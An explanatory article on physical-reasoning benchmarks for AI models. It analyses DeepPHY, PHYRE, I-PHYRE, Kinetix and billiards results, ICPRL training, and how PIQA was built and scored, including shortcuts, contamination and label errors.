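o3's 23.1% is not directly comparable with the trained agents' scores in the 40s and 80s. Their scores are AUCCESS, a weighted average over 100 attempts, whereas o3's is the share of puzzles solved by the tenth attempt. The trained agents had also practised on up to 2,000 PHYRE puzzles and chose from 1,000 or 10,000 placements, while o3 chose from 125. Placing a ball so that it overlaps another object uses up an attempt in DeepPHY but not in PHYRE. Xu and colleagues also pooled the test puzzles from the within-template and cross-template settings, since the distinction does not matter for a model that has not trained on either.

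The closest comparison is with Girdhar and colleagues' 2020 agent, which was trained for the task and, within ten attempts, solved 84.1% of puzzles with familiar designs and 39.2% of those with new ones. On this measure, o3 did much worse, though the grid may account for part of the difference.

Xu and colleagues do not report whether every puzzle still has a solution on their grid. PHYRE only guarantees that more than about one placement in 100,000 works, and a set of 125 could easily miss them all. The random player's results allow an estimate. If every puzzle had at least one winning choice among the 125, a player choosing evenly at random would solve about 33% of the puzzles in 50 tries:

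1 − (124/125)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.33

Across five runs of ten attempts each, the random player solved only 22.7% of the puzzles at least once. If it chose evenly, it should have solved at least about 33% of the solvable puzzles, so at most about 69% of all the puzzles had a solution (0.227 / 0.33 ≈ 0.69). Roughly three puzzles in ten, and possibly many more, were therefore impossible on the grid. o3 solved about a third or more of the puzzles it could have solved.

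The 50 people whom Parés-Morlans and colleagues tested did better than o3, solving at least 36.6% of their one-ball puzzles within ten attempts. But the people could put the ball anywhere, and their lead might shrink considerably if both had the same choices.

### Removing blocks and running motors

o3 did far better on *I-PHYRE* (2023), a set of 40 puzzles by the same four researchers who had questioned the value of prediction. Here the player adds nothing to the scene. It removes grey blocks at chosen moments so that every red ball falls into an abyss, and it has to submit the whole schedule in advance. Some scenes also contain springs, rigid rods or loose blocks that get in the way.

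o3 solved 81.67% of these puzzles within ten attempts, compared with 23.1% on PHYRE. Xu and colleagues take such scores as a sign that the leading models can plan over time and reason about causes. The random player weakens that reading, because it solved 62.5% within ten attempts and 82.5% in at least one of three runs. There is not much to get wrong in some of the puzzles: one example has just four removable blocks. Eleven of the 16 models did worse than the random player.

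First attempts are better evidence here because repeated tries give more chances to succeed by luck. o3 solved 39.2% of the puzzles at the first attempt, nearly twice the random player's 20.5%, so it evidently understood something about the scenes. But most of the difference between 82% and 23% comes from how much error each set of puzzles allows, so it doesn't prove that o3 is good at timing and bad at placing.

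Kinetix requires continuous control. Its levels are two-dimensional machines made of shapes, joints, motors and thrusters. The player operates the motors and thrusters to make a green part touch a blue one while avoiding anything red. Xu and colleagues used 74 hand-made levels, let the models act up to 16 times in each, and showed them a new picture after every action.

The best overall result was 27.5%, six percentage points above random play. On the 40 largest levels, no model solved more than 14.2%. In one level, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly predicted that its first action would carry an object up and to the right, towards the target. It then repeated the action without accounting for the speed the object had already gained, and hit an obstacle. Xu and colleagues saw this pattern elsewhere and concluded that the models were better at describing physical events than controlling them.

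### A perfect score at billiards

DeepPHY's highest score, in billiards, is also its least meaningful. The game is a simplified nine-ball in which the player has to pocket the 9-ball and must always hit the lowest-numbered ball on the table first. Xu and colleagues aimed the cue automatically at that ball, so the model chose only one of three speeds and one of nine places to strike the cue ball. It had up to 15 shots.

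GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, won all 100 games, which involved angles, speed and spin. The two researchers who played for comparison also always won, but they needed 12.3 shots on average, while the model needed about eight.

GPT-4o-mini had played the same shot every time, at medium speed with top spin. (Xu and colleagues write in their summary that the models habitually shot at maximum power, but their detailed results list this model's speed as medium.) The researchers had set the model's randomness so low that its answer never changed, and the simulator added none, so the 100 games were in effect one game repeated 100 times. The fixed shot happened to win it, with the 9-ball falling on the eighth shot.

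Other results confirm that the score reflects little skill. A random player won 48% of the time. When the prompt also asked for a prediction, GPT-4o-mini's score dropped to 50%, while the smallest Qwen2.5-VL model, which was weak at almost everything else, got 100% with its own fixed shot. Xu and colleagues found no model that used spin to plan the next shot. They marked the fixed-shot scores as misleading and left them out of their rankings. Testing with a few dozen different opening layouts would have made the problem obvious from the score alone.

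### Learning from a failed attempt

People rarely solve such puzzles on the first attempt, but they solve them quickly. In Virtual Tools, they averaged 4.5 attempts per level, and the model that came close to this number learned from both its real and its simulated failures. Under this account, a solver adjusts an idea after a near miss and tries something else after a hopeless result.

The trained PHYRE agents do not adjust their choices after a failed attempt. RPIN and SlotFormer rank 10,000 placements before the first attempt and then try them in that order, so their high scores come from good first guesses.

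The models in DeepPHY saw the results of their failed attempts but made little use of them. o3 solved 2.9% of the puzzles on its first attempt and 4.1% of the remaining ones on its second. After that, its success rate fell steadily, to under 2% on each of the last three attempts. Some decline is inevitable because the easy puzzles are solved first, leaving harder ones for later attempts. Still, the small rise on the second attempt is the only visible sign of learning. o3's average of 4.6 attempts per solved puzzle is similar to the human figure from Virtual Tools, but it excludes the three-quarters of puzzles that o3 never solved.

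In March 2026, the same group tried to train this ability in *ICPRL* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2026). They started with Qwen2.5-VL models of 3 and 7 billion parameters and had them play PHYRE and I-PHYRE repeatedly while showing them their earlier failures. They used a form of reinforcement learning in which the model produces several responses to the same situation, and training makes those that did better than the average for that set more likely. The method calculates credit separately for each attempt. A later success also counts towards the attempts before it, but by 5% less for each step back.

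They also trained a separate world model to estimate an action's chance of success. At test time, the playing model proposes 32 actions, some of them identical. For PHYRE, the world model rates the proposals along with slightly shifted versions of them, which favours placements that would still work despite a small error. The system then carries out the highest-rated action.

For these tests, Xu and colleagues used a finer PHYRE grid with 64 cells and eight sizes, or 512 choices, and retested every model on puzzles held out from training, so the figures differ from those in DeepPHY. The 7-billion-parameter system solved 45.6% of the PHYRE puzzles within ten attempts, compared with 10.1% for the same model without training, 10.8% for random play and 30.8% for o3. On I-PHYRE, the trained system solved 93.3% and o3 solved 86.7%, but those test puzzles come from a pool of only 40, and one puzzle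 changes a score by several points.

Most of the improvement came from practice rather than the world model. Without the world model, the trained player solved 43.2% of the puzzles on PHYRE and 90.0% on I-PHYRE. Adding the world model raised these scores by two or three points, about what Girdhar and colleagues gained from forward prediction on familiar designs. When o3 served as its own world model, its PHYRE score fell from 30.8% to 25.6%.

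In a smaller experiment, Xu and colleagues trained one version of the 7-billion-parameter model on examples solved at the first attempt, and another on records in which an expert model failed several times before it succeeded. Both versions learned by imitation from the same number of examples. On I-PHYRE, the version trained on immediate successes solved 35.6% of the puzzles at the first attempt and no more in the next nine, while the version trained on records with failures rose from 12.2% to 50.0%. The pattern on PHYRE was similar but weaker. The first version rose from 13.2% to 29.1%, and the second from 3.7% to 36.1%. This suggests that a model can learn to recover from mistakes by imitating examples of recovery, but not from correct answers alone.

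It is less clear whether the trained models learned physics or just the two games they practised on. A model trained only on PHYRE solved 28.9% of I-PHYRE, and one trained only on I-PHYRE solved 8.3% of PHYRE, both slightly less than before training. Results on games outside the training set varied. The best evidence for transfer comes from Angry Birds, where the model trained on both PHYRE and I-PHYRE solved 47.1% of the levels, compared with 20.6% for the untrained model. On Cut the Rope, its score rose from 9.1% to 21.2%, still below that of Claude 4.0 Opus.

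Xu and colleagues also emphasise billiards, where their system won 71% of the time and o3 won 25.7%. But o3 had done much worse than random play there, and a model that repeated one shot had already got a perfect score. On Kinetix, the trained system solved 19.0% of the levels, compared with 21.4% for random play. They attribute this to Kinetix requiring fine control of connected parts, which the system had no chance to practise on PHYRE or I-PHYRE.

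## How was PIQA built, and what did it first show?

PIQA consists of written goals, each with two solutions to choose between, and uses no simulator. In one item, the goal is to separate egg whites from the yolk using a water bottle. One solution is to squeeze the bottle, press it against the yolk and release. The other is to press the bottle against the yolk and keep pushing. The first is right because the bottle creates suction only when it springs back, and that suction lifts the yolk.

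Goals average about eight words and solutions about 21. In many items, the correct answer depends on a small detail. In one, the goal is to prepare a cage for a guinea pig, and the solutions differ only in whether the bedding is ripped paper or ripped jeans.

Bisk and colleagues built PIQA to test whether a machine can learn physical commonsense from text alone. They expected this to be hard, mainly because of reporting bias.

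### What people leave out of text

Reporting bias is the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, measured it in about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared almost four times as often as "breathed", and people's eyes came up about 390 times as often as their spleens. A crash was about 650 times as likely on a motorcycle as in a plane per mile travelled in the United States in 2006, but the text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

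Gordon and Van Durme argue that people leave out what their listeners already know and talk about what is interesting. A writer mentions that a pencil is blue but rarely that it is yellow. People know before they can speak that solid objects keep their shape and that you can't grab something out of reach, so such facts hardly ever appear in text.

Bisk and colleagues concluded that much of physical commonsense would be missing from a language model's training text, because few people write down facts like a toothpick being a bad tool for applying eyeshadow.

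But text also reveals unstated facts indirectly. Gordon and Van Durme give the example "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break", which implies that dropped glasses often break. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), models also correctly rate impossible events as unlikely because such events almost never appear in their training text. Reporting bias makes it harder to tell likely events from unlikely ones, because people write so much about unusual ones. A text-trained model might therefore reject a PIQA solution that nobody would write down, but struggle when both solutions read like sensible advice.

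Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked language models for the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large models can overcome certain types of reporting bias (*Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*).

### Writing goals, solutions and tricks

Reporting bias also affected PIQA's writers. When Bisk and colleagues first let paid crowdworkers choose tasks and tools freely, the workers mostly thought of things like forks, knives, hammers and drills, and rarely of shower curtains or sidewalk chalk. The researchers therefore gave each writer a link to a project on instructables.com, a website where people post instructions for everything from cooking to car repair. The projects came from six categories: costumes, outdoors, crafts, home, food and workshop.

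The writer glanced at the project and wrote two items inspired by it, without summarising it. Each item needed a goal, a correct solution and a "trick", a similar answer that would lead to a mistake. The instructions required subtle tricks and ruled out obvious ones, such as using motor oil for cooking. Requiring two items made it more likely that one would concern a later step of the project, where the writer has to state what must already be in place.

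Many writers created the incorrect solution by changing a word or two of their correct one. Some added a negation or changed a number, while others swapped an object or action for a related one that would not work. As a result, correct and incorrect solutions have almost the same distribution of lengths and share at least 85% of their vocabulary. Hoffmann, Li and colleagues (2021) found in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* that always choosing the longer solution works about as well as guessing.

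Other workers then checked the items, and Bisk and colleagues dropped those with low agreement. This removed some correct items that required expert knowledge, such as woodworking terms. It probably also raised the human score, because people tend to agree on the remaining items.

The choice of website partly undermines the argument from reporting bias. Instructions include steps that people would omit in conversation, and PIQA deliberately favours unusual uses of objects, which people like to write about. The correct solutions may therefore be better represented in text than most physical commonsense.

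### AFLite, step by step

People who invent wrong answers tend to leave traces, such as a habit of using certain words, and a model can use these as shortcuts. To reduce this problem, Bisk and colleagues used AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", which removes items that are too easy to predict from patterns in the other items. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, describe the procedure in detail. For PIQA, it works like this:

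1. Set aside 5,000 items and train BERT, a language model from Google, to choose between their solutions.
2. Run all the other items through this trained BERT and save its internal features, which are lists of numbers. These features stay fixed from now on.
3. Split the items at random into two parts. Train a linear classifier, which can only compute a weighted sum of the features, on one part and have it predict the answers in the other. Repeat this with many random splits.
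4. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of correct predictions among all those made when the item was not in the training part.
5. Remove the items with the highest scores, up to a fixed number, provided that their scores reach a set threshold.
6. Return to step 3 with the remaining items. Stop when too few items reach the threshold or the set has shrunk to a chosen minimum size.

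Suppose the classifiers predict an item's answer 20 times without having trained on it and are right 19 times, giving it a score of 0.95. They evidently learned a pattern from other items that reveals this item's answer, so AFLite removes the item. The method's main advantage over searching for suspicious words by hand is that researchers don't need to identify the pattern.

Le Bras and colleagues showed that the repetition helps by testing AFLite on SNLI, a benchmark in which models judge whether one sentence follows from another. RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT, scored 62.6% on the filtered items. When the researchers instead removed the same number of items in a single round with a single model, it scored 72.1%, so more of the giveaways had remained.

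AFLite finds only patterns that a linear classifier can detect in BERT's features, and a different or stronger model may find others. It also can't distinguish items with giveaways from genuinely easy ones, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that it may remove the latter. Human accuracy on SNLI fell from 88.1% to 80.3% after filtering with BERT's features. A low score on a filtered benchmark may therefore understate how well a model handles ordinary cases. Bisk and colleagues do not report how many PIQA items the filter removed.

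The final benchmark has 16,113 training items, 1,838 validation items and 3,084 test items, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "Physical Interaction: Question Answering"*. The test answers are secret. Teams had to submit their systems to an online leaderboard and could do so at most once a week, so that they could not gradually tune their systems to the test.

### The 2019 results

Bisk and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT, BERT and Facebook's RoBERTa, three language models already trained on large amounts of text. They trained each one further on PIQA's training items. The model received the goal together with one solution at a time, scored each solution and chose the higher-scoring one.

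| Accuracy on PIQA in 2019 | Parameters | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT | 124 million | 70.9% | 69.2% |
| BERT | 340 million | 67.1% | 66.8% |
| RoBERTa | 355 million | 79.2% | 77.1% |
| People (majority vote) | – | 94.9% | – |

RoBERTa's test score is almost 18 percentage points below the human score, but the two scores come from different items. Even the researchers could not see the test answers, so people answered validation items. RoBERTa scored 79.2% on those, slightly less than 16 points below the human score. The human score also comes from majority votes among people who had each scored at least 90% on a qualifying task, so an average person would probably score lower.

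Some validation answers marked wrong were actually correct, but confirming this required a web search. Bisk and colleagues therefore thought that models trained on large amounts of web text might eventually beat people. By November 2026, LLM Reference's PIQA leaderboard listed Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base at 96.0%.

BERT came last even though it beat GPT on most other benchmarks at the time, probably because the filter used BERT's features to decide which items to remove. This kind of filtering can put BERT at a large disadvantage. On SNLI, it lowered BERT's score from 91.3% to 61.8% and RoBERTa's from 92.6% to 71.4%, widening the gap between them from about one point to almost ten. PIQA's 2019 ranking is therefore poor evidence that GPT was better at physical commonsense than BERT. The filter probably lowered RoBERTa's PIQA score too, though by less.

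### Choosing a solution without the goal

Later experiments showed that the filter had missed a lot. Branco, Branco and colleagues (2021), in *Shortcutted Commonsense*, trained RoBERTa on PIQA with parts of each item hidden. It scored 79.5% on the validation set when given the full items and 73.5% when given only the two solutions, so about four-fifths of its advantage over guessing did not depend on the goal. Even without the goal, RoBERTa scored higher than GPT had with it in 2019.

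Hoffmann and colleagues found the same weakness in models not trained on PIQA. Their smallest model, with 44 million parameters, chose the correct solution 60.2% of the time without the goal and 62.6% with it. Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, scored 73.2% and 80.5%. Much of the improvement from greater size therefore occurred even when the models were not shown the goal.

Careless wording may be one cause. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check PIQA for grammatical errors and typos. It flagged 34% of the incorrect solutions but only 13% of the correct ones. The incorrect solution about the egg begins "Place the water bottle and press it against the yolk", which is awkward English whatever the goal. Branco and colleagues looked for individual words that gave answers away, but found none common and reliable enough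 to explain RoBERTa's score.

A model can also use physical knowledge to answer without seeing the goal. The wrong answer to the outdoor-pillow question requires inflating a tin can, which is impossible, and another wrong answer relies on pushing on a bottle to create suction, which does not work. Someone who knows this can reject both answers without seeing the goals. Branco and colleagues doubt that such answers explain the result, because most wrong answers are not that absurd. Still, the 73.5% probably reflects some real knowledge as well as shortcuts, and hiding the goal does not separate the two.

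### Where RoBERTa went wrong

About 60% of PIQA's solution pairs differ by only one or two words, so Bisk and colleagues could check which words RoBERTa handled well. They took validation items whose solutions differed by a single word or short phrase and calculated RoBERTa's accuracy for each common word.

| Word that differs between the solutions | RoBERTa's accuracy |
|---|---|
| spoon | 90% |
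| water | 75% |
| freeze | 66% |
| before, after, top, bottom | close to 50% |

"PIQA: Reasoning about Physical Commonsense in Natural Language" attributes the difference in RoBERTa's accuracy on "spoon" and "water" to spoons having few uses and water having many. The common substitutes for a spoon in PIQA are sharp or pronged things such as knives, forks and toothpicks, which seldom do a spoon's job. Water can be swapped for milk, alcohol and many other liquids, and whether that works depends on the task. RoBERTa did worse than average on "water" even though the answer depended on that word in about 300 training items.

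Some of these figures are unreliable because they come from few items. If "water" is as common in the validation set as in the training set, its 75% comes from only about 34 items, and luck could easily move it by seven points, more than the roughly four-point gap between it and RoBERTa's overall 79%. The 66% for "freeze" covers a single verb, so it is weak evidence for Bisk and colleagues' conclusion that verbs in general are difficult.

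The result for "before", "after", "top" and "bottom" is more convincing because it holds across four words. One of these items asks how to remove the stem from a strawberry with a straw. Pushing the straw in from the bottom makes the stem pop off, but RoBERTa chose the top. Both versions read equally well, so judging which sounds more normal is little help, but a person can get the answer at once by picturing the straw moving through the fruit.

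RoBERTa also had trouble with unusual uses of familiar things. When asked how to add feet to a coaster, it chose fastening a board underneath with zip ties and a glue gun over the correct answer, gluing on four slices cut from a glue stick. By contrast, it answered correctly that paper liners protect a non-stick muffin pan and that nobody should pierce an ear with a needle half an inch thick. Bisk and colleagues point out that these are conventional answers, which may have appeared in the model's training text.

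RoBERTa's accuracy tended to fall somewhat as the two solutions became less alike, so small differences between them were not the main source of difficulty. RoBERTa may have done worse on less similar pairs because it had to compare two whole methods.

### Physics, convenience and convention

Many items require knowledge of what objects are like. The outdoor pillow item depends on flexibility, and choosing whether to put filling "onto" or "into" a hard taco shell depends on the shell's shape. In an item about finding something lost on a carpet, the correct answer is to cover the end of a vacuum cleaner with a hair net rather than a solid seal, because air has to pass through. Other items require knowledge of the order of steps, where things go, or which materials can replace one another.

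In other items, both solutions would work, but one is more sensible. Bisk and colleagues call this "commonsense convenience". Their example asks how to keep all the clocks in a house accurate. The wrong answer, though physically possible, is to have one person stand at a solar clock outside once a month and shout the time to another, who walks from clock to clock. The right answer is to buy digital clocks.

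Branco and colleagues quote an item that is harder to defend, about what could help to filter water on a camping trip. The correct answer is coffee filters rather than a filtration system such as a Brita pitcher, although the pitcher is made for filtering water. Coffee filters are cheaper and easier to carry, so the item seems to test what is practical on a campsite.

Bisk and colleagues do not say how many items turn on convenience or convention. Of the nine complete items printed in their paper, the clocks clearly do. So, arguably, does the one about ear piercing, where the right answer is to see a professional. But they chose these examples as illustrations, so two out of nine is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. They also counted PIQA's most common words and found many about physical properties and handling, such as "dry", "sharp", "cut" and "soak". This confirms that the items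 are about physical activities, but the deciding difference between two solutions can still be cost, effort or custom. (*Global PIQA*, a multilingual successor from 2025, deliberately includes cultural and basic world knowledge.)

Bisk and colleagues wanted PIQA to support their view that learning about the world from language alone is limiting. They warned that a high score could be misleading, because a team might "match" people by finding a large source of similar material and training heavily on it, which they wrote was "very much *not the point*". They believed that knowledge should come from interacting with the world and that language should serve to communicate it.

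## What does a high PIQA score mean today?

By late 2026, the best reported PIQA score was slightly above the human score. Baidu reported 96.0% for ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base in its model card, as quoted on LLM Reference's leaderboard, compared with 94.9% for the majority vote of Bisk and colleagues' annotators. But other developers report only about 84 or 85% for strong models from the last two years. Much of that gap seems to come from how developers pose the questions to their models.

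### Scores in late 2026

A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pre-training that produces a base model. Later stages teach it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) introduces a base model with 280 billion parameters, released after pre-training on 33.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). In April 2026, Tencent published PIQA scores for four other base models, including its own Hy3-preview-Base.

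| Model | Score | Solved examples in the prompt | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 96.0% | 5 | Baidu |
| Three rivals in Baidu's comparison | 93.6% to 95.2% | 5 | Baidu |
| Kimi-K2 base | 84.9% | 4 | Tencent |
| GLM-4.5 base | 84.7% | 4 | Tencent |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 84.4% | 4 | Tencent |
| DeepSeek-V3 base | 84.2% | 4 | Tencent |
| DeepSeek-V3 base | 84.7% | 0 | DeepSeek |
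| Gopher (2021) | 81.8% | 0 | Google DeepMind |
| OpenELM-270M | 69.8% | 0 | Apple |

LLM Reference ranks only the model that each card introduces, so its leaderboard omits the three rivals on Baidu's card, which would otherwise take the three places after ERNIE. Without them, ERNIE seems to be far ahead, because the next model listed is Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE-instruct, with 88.6%.

One of those rivals is probably Hy3-preview-Base. 智东西's article on the release, *280B总参数、14B激活！百度开源文心5.5 Flash Base，拿下同尺寸SOTA* (2026), names three models in Baidu's comparison: DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, Hy3-preview-Base and MiMo-V2.5-Base. If these are the three in the PIQA results, Hy3-preview-Base scored at least 93.6% in Baidu's test and 84.4% in Tencent's. The model would be the same in both tests, so the nine-point difference would have to come from how it was tested.

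The number of solved examples in the prompt is an unlikely cause. DeepSeek tested its V3 model with no examples and Tencent tested it with four, but their results differ by half a point.

### Why developers still run PIQA

Tencent reports PIQA scores only for base models. For the finished Hy3 preview, it reports results on science olympiad problems, a doctoral qualifying exam in mathematics and coding tasks. LLM Reference's list of 21 models includes none from OpenAI or Anthropic, and the only Google models on it are Gopher (2021) and Chinchilla (2022).

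PIQA suits base models because its items are short and a tester can score them without the model writing anything. Running it takes little compute, so developers can repeat it many times during training. Its scores also differ clearly between small models. Apple's OpenELM models score 69.8%, 72.3%, 75.6% and 78.2% as they grow from 270 million to 3 billion parameters. Even the smallest does about as well as GPT did in 2019, although GPT had trained on PIQA and OpenELM was tested without any solved examples.

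Researchers also use PIQA to check the effect of a design choice. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026), a study of tokenizers (the programs that split text into the units a language model processes), includes PIQA among its English benchmarks.

PIQA is much less useful for telling large models apart. The four base models in Tencent's table score within 0.7 points of one another, although the largest has three and a half times as many parameters as the smallest. On MATH, a set of competition problems, their scores range from 59% to 76%.

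### Two ways of scoring

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a tester can calculate how probable each solution is as a continuation of the goal by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The more probable solution counts as the model's choice. Testers usually add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying them.

Suppose that solution A has 20 tokens and a log-probability of −40, while solution B has 25 tokens and −45. A has the higher total, so it wins if the tester compares totals. But every extra token lowers the total, which puts longer solutions at a disadvantage. To correct for this, the tester can divide by the number of tokens:

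A: −40 / 20 = −2.0

B: −45 / 25 = −1.8

Now B wins. Each of its five extra tokens lowers its total by only one unit, compared with an average of two for A's tokens, so they raise B's average. In general, a longer solution with a lower total wins on the average whenever the gap between the totals, divided by the number of extra tokens, is smaller than the shorter solution's average drop per token.

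Token counts also depend on the tokenizer, so two models' scores for the same sentence may be divided by different numbers. *Global PIQA* avoids this by dividing by length in bytes, the units in which computers store text. If A takes up 90 bytes and B 95, A again scores higher, at −0.44 to B's −0.47.

The choice of rule changes the answer less often on PIQA than on tests with longer and more varied answers. Dividing by length cannot change which solution scores higher when both have the same length, and most PIQA pairs differ by only a word or two. The choice of rule is unlikely to explain a nine-point difference, but it could explain a small one, such as that between Gopher's 80.5% in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* and its 81.8% in Google DeepMind's report on the model.

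The other way of scoring is to show the model both solutions, labelled with letters or numbers, ask which is right, and have a program check the reply. *Global PIQA* let models write up to 2,048 tokens, which gave them room to reason before answering. Baidu's card labels its PIQA result "EM", which normally stands for exact match, meaning the model's written answer has to match the correct one. Tencent doesn't state its method, but its scores are typical of scoring by comparing probabilities.

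A solution's probability reflects how likely someone is to write it, so unusual wording counts against a correct answer, and reporting bias can affect the result directly. A model that is shown both solutions and asked to choose can find the word that differs and consider what it changes. In the example of the strawberry and the straw, both solutions read equally well, so their probabilities may be almost the same, but a model asked to choose can work out which end the stem is on.

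*Global PIQA* found that, among models of up to about 2 to 4 billion parameters, base models scored by comparing answer probabilities beat instruction-trained models that had to reply. Having to reply may lower a small model's score because the model fails to follow the instructions, even when it could pick the right answer. For large models, however, the difference between Baidu's and Tencent's results suggests that comparing probabilities understates their ability.

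Gopher scored 81.8% on PIQA in 2021, and LLM Reference lists Tencent's newer Hy4 flash base at 84.4%, a gain of less than three points. The jump from 84.4% to 96.0% probably comes more from the change of method than from better training.

### Contamination

A high score could also mean that a model saw the items, or the web pages behind them, during training. OpenAI's researchers checked this for GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). GPT-3 scored 82.8% on PIQA's test set with a few solved examples in its prompt. It could not have memorised the test answers, because they were secret and OpenAI had collected its training text before the test items came out. But that text included some of the web pages that PIQA's writers had used.

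Brown and colleagues searched for test items that shared long runs of words with the training text and flagged 29% of them. GPT-3 scored 3 percentage points lower on the remaining items than on the full set, which implies that it scored about ten points higher on the flagged items than on the others (3 / 0.29 ≈ 10).

Memorisation could explain the drop, but a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar one. Brown and colleagues therefore suspected that the flagged items were easier. They could not prove this, so they marked the PIQA result with an asterisk.

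In a similar check for *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta classed 55% of PIQA's items as contaminated and estimated that this raised scores by about eight points. The estimate is probably too high, because Meta chose the overlap threshold for each benchmark that gave the largest significant gain. The gain was about the same for models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. If memorisation were the main cause, the largest model should have gained the most, so the similar gains fit the explanation that items resembling web text are easier.

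Newer models have had more opportunity to see PIQA's answers, because its training and validation items have been available for download, with answers, for years. Some developers have also deliberately trained on these items. According to *Global PIQA*, Üstün and colleagues machine-translated PIQA into 93 languages to train a model called Aya. Searching training data for PIQA's English wording would not find these translations.

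Contamination could therefore explain part of any recent score, including ERNIE's, but not a difference between two tests of the same model, because the model was trained on the same text both times. *Global PIQA* provides the best evidence on whether models can answer items they haven't seen, because it contains newly written items.

### Choosing without the goal

*A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* reports that Gopher chose the right PIQA answer 73.2% of the time without seeing the goal and 80.5% of the time with it. This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, that PIQA "resists surface heuristics" because its options are deliberately close in plausibility.

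A simple calculation shows how much the goal mattered. Suppose that Gopher could settle a share f of the items from the solutions alone and guessed on the rest:

f + (1 − f) / 2 = 0.732, so f ≈ 0.46

On this assumption, about 54% of the items required reading the goal. Gopher needed to get only about 64% of those right to score 80.5% overall, and guessing would get 50%. Its overall score therefore greatly overstated how well it matched solutions to goals.

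The same calculation gives a different result for ERNIE, which scored 96.0%. If ERNIE could also settle 46% of items from the solutions alone, it must have got about 93% of the others right. For it to reach its score without using the goal at all, f would have to be 0.92, twice Gopher's value. A stronger model may well settle more items this way than Gopher did, partly through real knowledge of what objects can do, but it's hard to see how ERNIE could reach 96% without using the goal on many items.

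*What the HellaSwag?* (Chizhov, Nee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar weakness in HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose the best of four continuations of a text. More than 65% of models' choices stayed the same when the researchers removed the question or replaced it with meaningless filler text. That figure should not be applied to PIQA, because it counts unchanged choices, whether right or wrong, and because a language model wrote HellaSwag's incorrect endings, while people wrote PIQA's incorrect answers.

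### Wrong and debatable labels

Some of PIQA's official answers are wrong or debatable, such as the choice of coffee filters over a water filtration system for a camping trip. When Bisk and colleagues measured human performance, the majority of annotators disagreed with the official answer on 5.1% of the validation items, or about 94 of 1,838. This is only a rough guide to the number of flawed answers, because some of the disagreements will be the annotators' mistakes, and the annotators may also have agreed with some wrong answers.

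Other commonsense benchmarks may have more serious problems than PIQA. For *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (2024), Palta, Balepur and colleagues collected 5,000 ratings of how plausible the answers were to 250 questions from Social IQa and CommonsenseQA. For more than 20% of the questions, the answer people rated most plausible was not the official one. A rate that high is unlikely for PIQA, whose annotators agreed with 94.9% of the official answers.

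Bad labels cannot explain why so many models are stuck near 85% on PIQA, because models can reach 95% with a different but still honest scoring method.

Label errors do matter for the highest scores. If 5% of the labels were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 95%, and a model that scored higher would have matched some of the wrong labels by luck, through shortcuts or from memory. If Baidu used the validation set, ERNIE's answers differ from about 74 labels, 20 fewer than the human majority's. That small lead is not evidence that ERNIE has better knowledge of household objects than people do.

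### What models learned from text

Contamination and shortcuts seem too small to account for today's scores, so models have probably learned a lot about everyday objects from text. *Global PIQA* supports this with new items, which in its main version are not translated from PIQA. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 95.6% on the items in Western European languages. Google also trained Gemini on images and video, so its score doesn't show what a model can learn from text alone. But Qwen 2.5, a text-only model from Alibaba with 72 billion parameters, scored 88.7% on the same languages.

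Bisk and colleagues had expected reporting bias to make such knowledge hard to learn. The amount of training text is probably one reason it did not. A remark that occurs once in ten billion tokens would appear more than 3,000 times in ERNIE's 33.5 trillion. People rarely write that a toothpick is a bad tool for applying eyeshadow, but they write a lot about toothpicks and about eyeshadow, and a model can combine the two.

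They were therefore too pessimistic about questions like PIQA's. They also held that knowledge of the world should come from interacting with it, and a high PIQA score does not show whether they were right. Most items test whether a model can judge if a method described in words makes sense. A model can correctly answer questions about whether a bag holds air or a tin can inflates without being able to predict where a thrown bag will land.

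### Physical commonsense in 116 language varieties

*Global PIQA* has the same format as PIQA, but 335 researchers from 65 countries wrote it in their own languages. They received co-authorship instead of pay. The organisers asked for items that were about the physical properties of objects and that an average native speaker would probably get right. They also encouraged contributors to draw on local food, customs and everyday things.

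Most of the 132 groups wrote their items by hand. One group spent a month adapting sentences that family and friends had said. Another read its items aloud to parents and grandparents to check that they sounded natural and realistic. Sixteen groups started with drafts from language models, and the two that reported how many drafts they kept had discarded about four-fifths or more.

The organisers removed items that were off-topic or too easy, then chose 100 for each of the 116 language varieties. About 60% of these are culturally specific, meaning they involve a word with no good English translation, a local tradition or story, or an answer that probably varies by region. Native speakers checked every item.

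| Accuracy on *Global PIQA*, October 2025 | Western Europe | East Asia | South Asia | Sub-Saharan Africa | All languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.6% | 91.0% | 90.0% | 80.2% | 91.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.6% | 91.4% | 88.2% | 74.7% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5 | 94.7% | 91.4% | 83.4% | 70.4% | 88.3% |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) | 86.1% | 82.2% | 82.6% | 67.2% | 82.4% |
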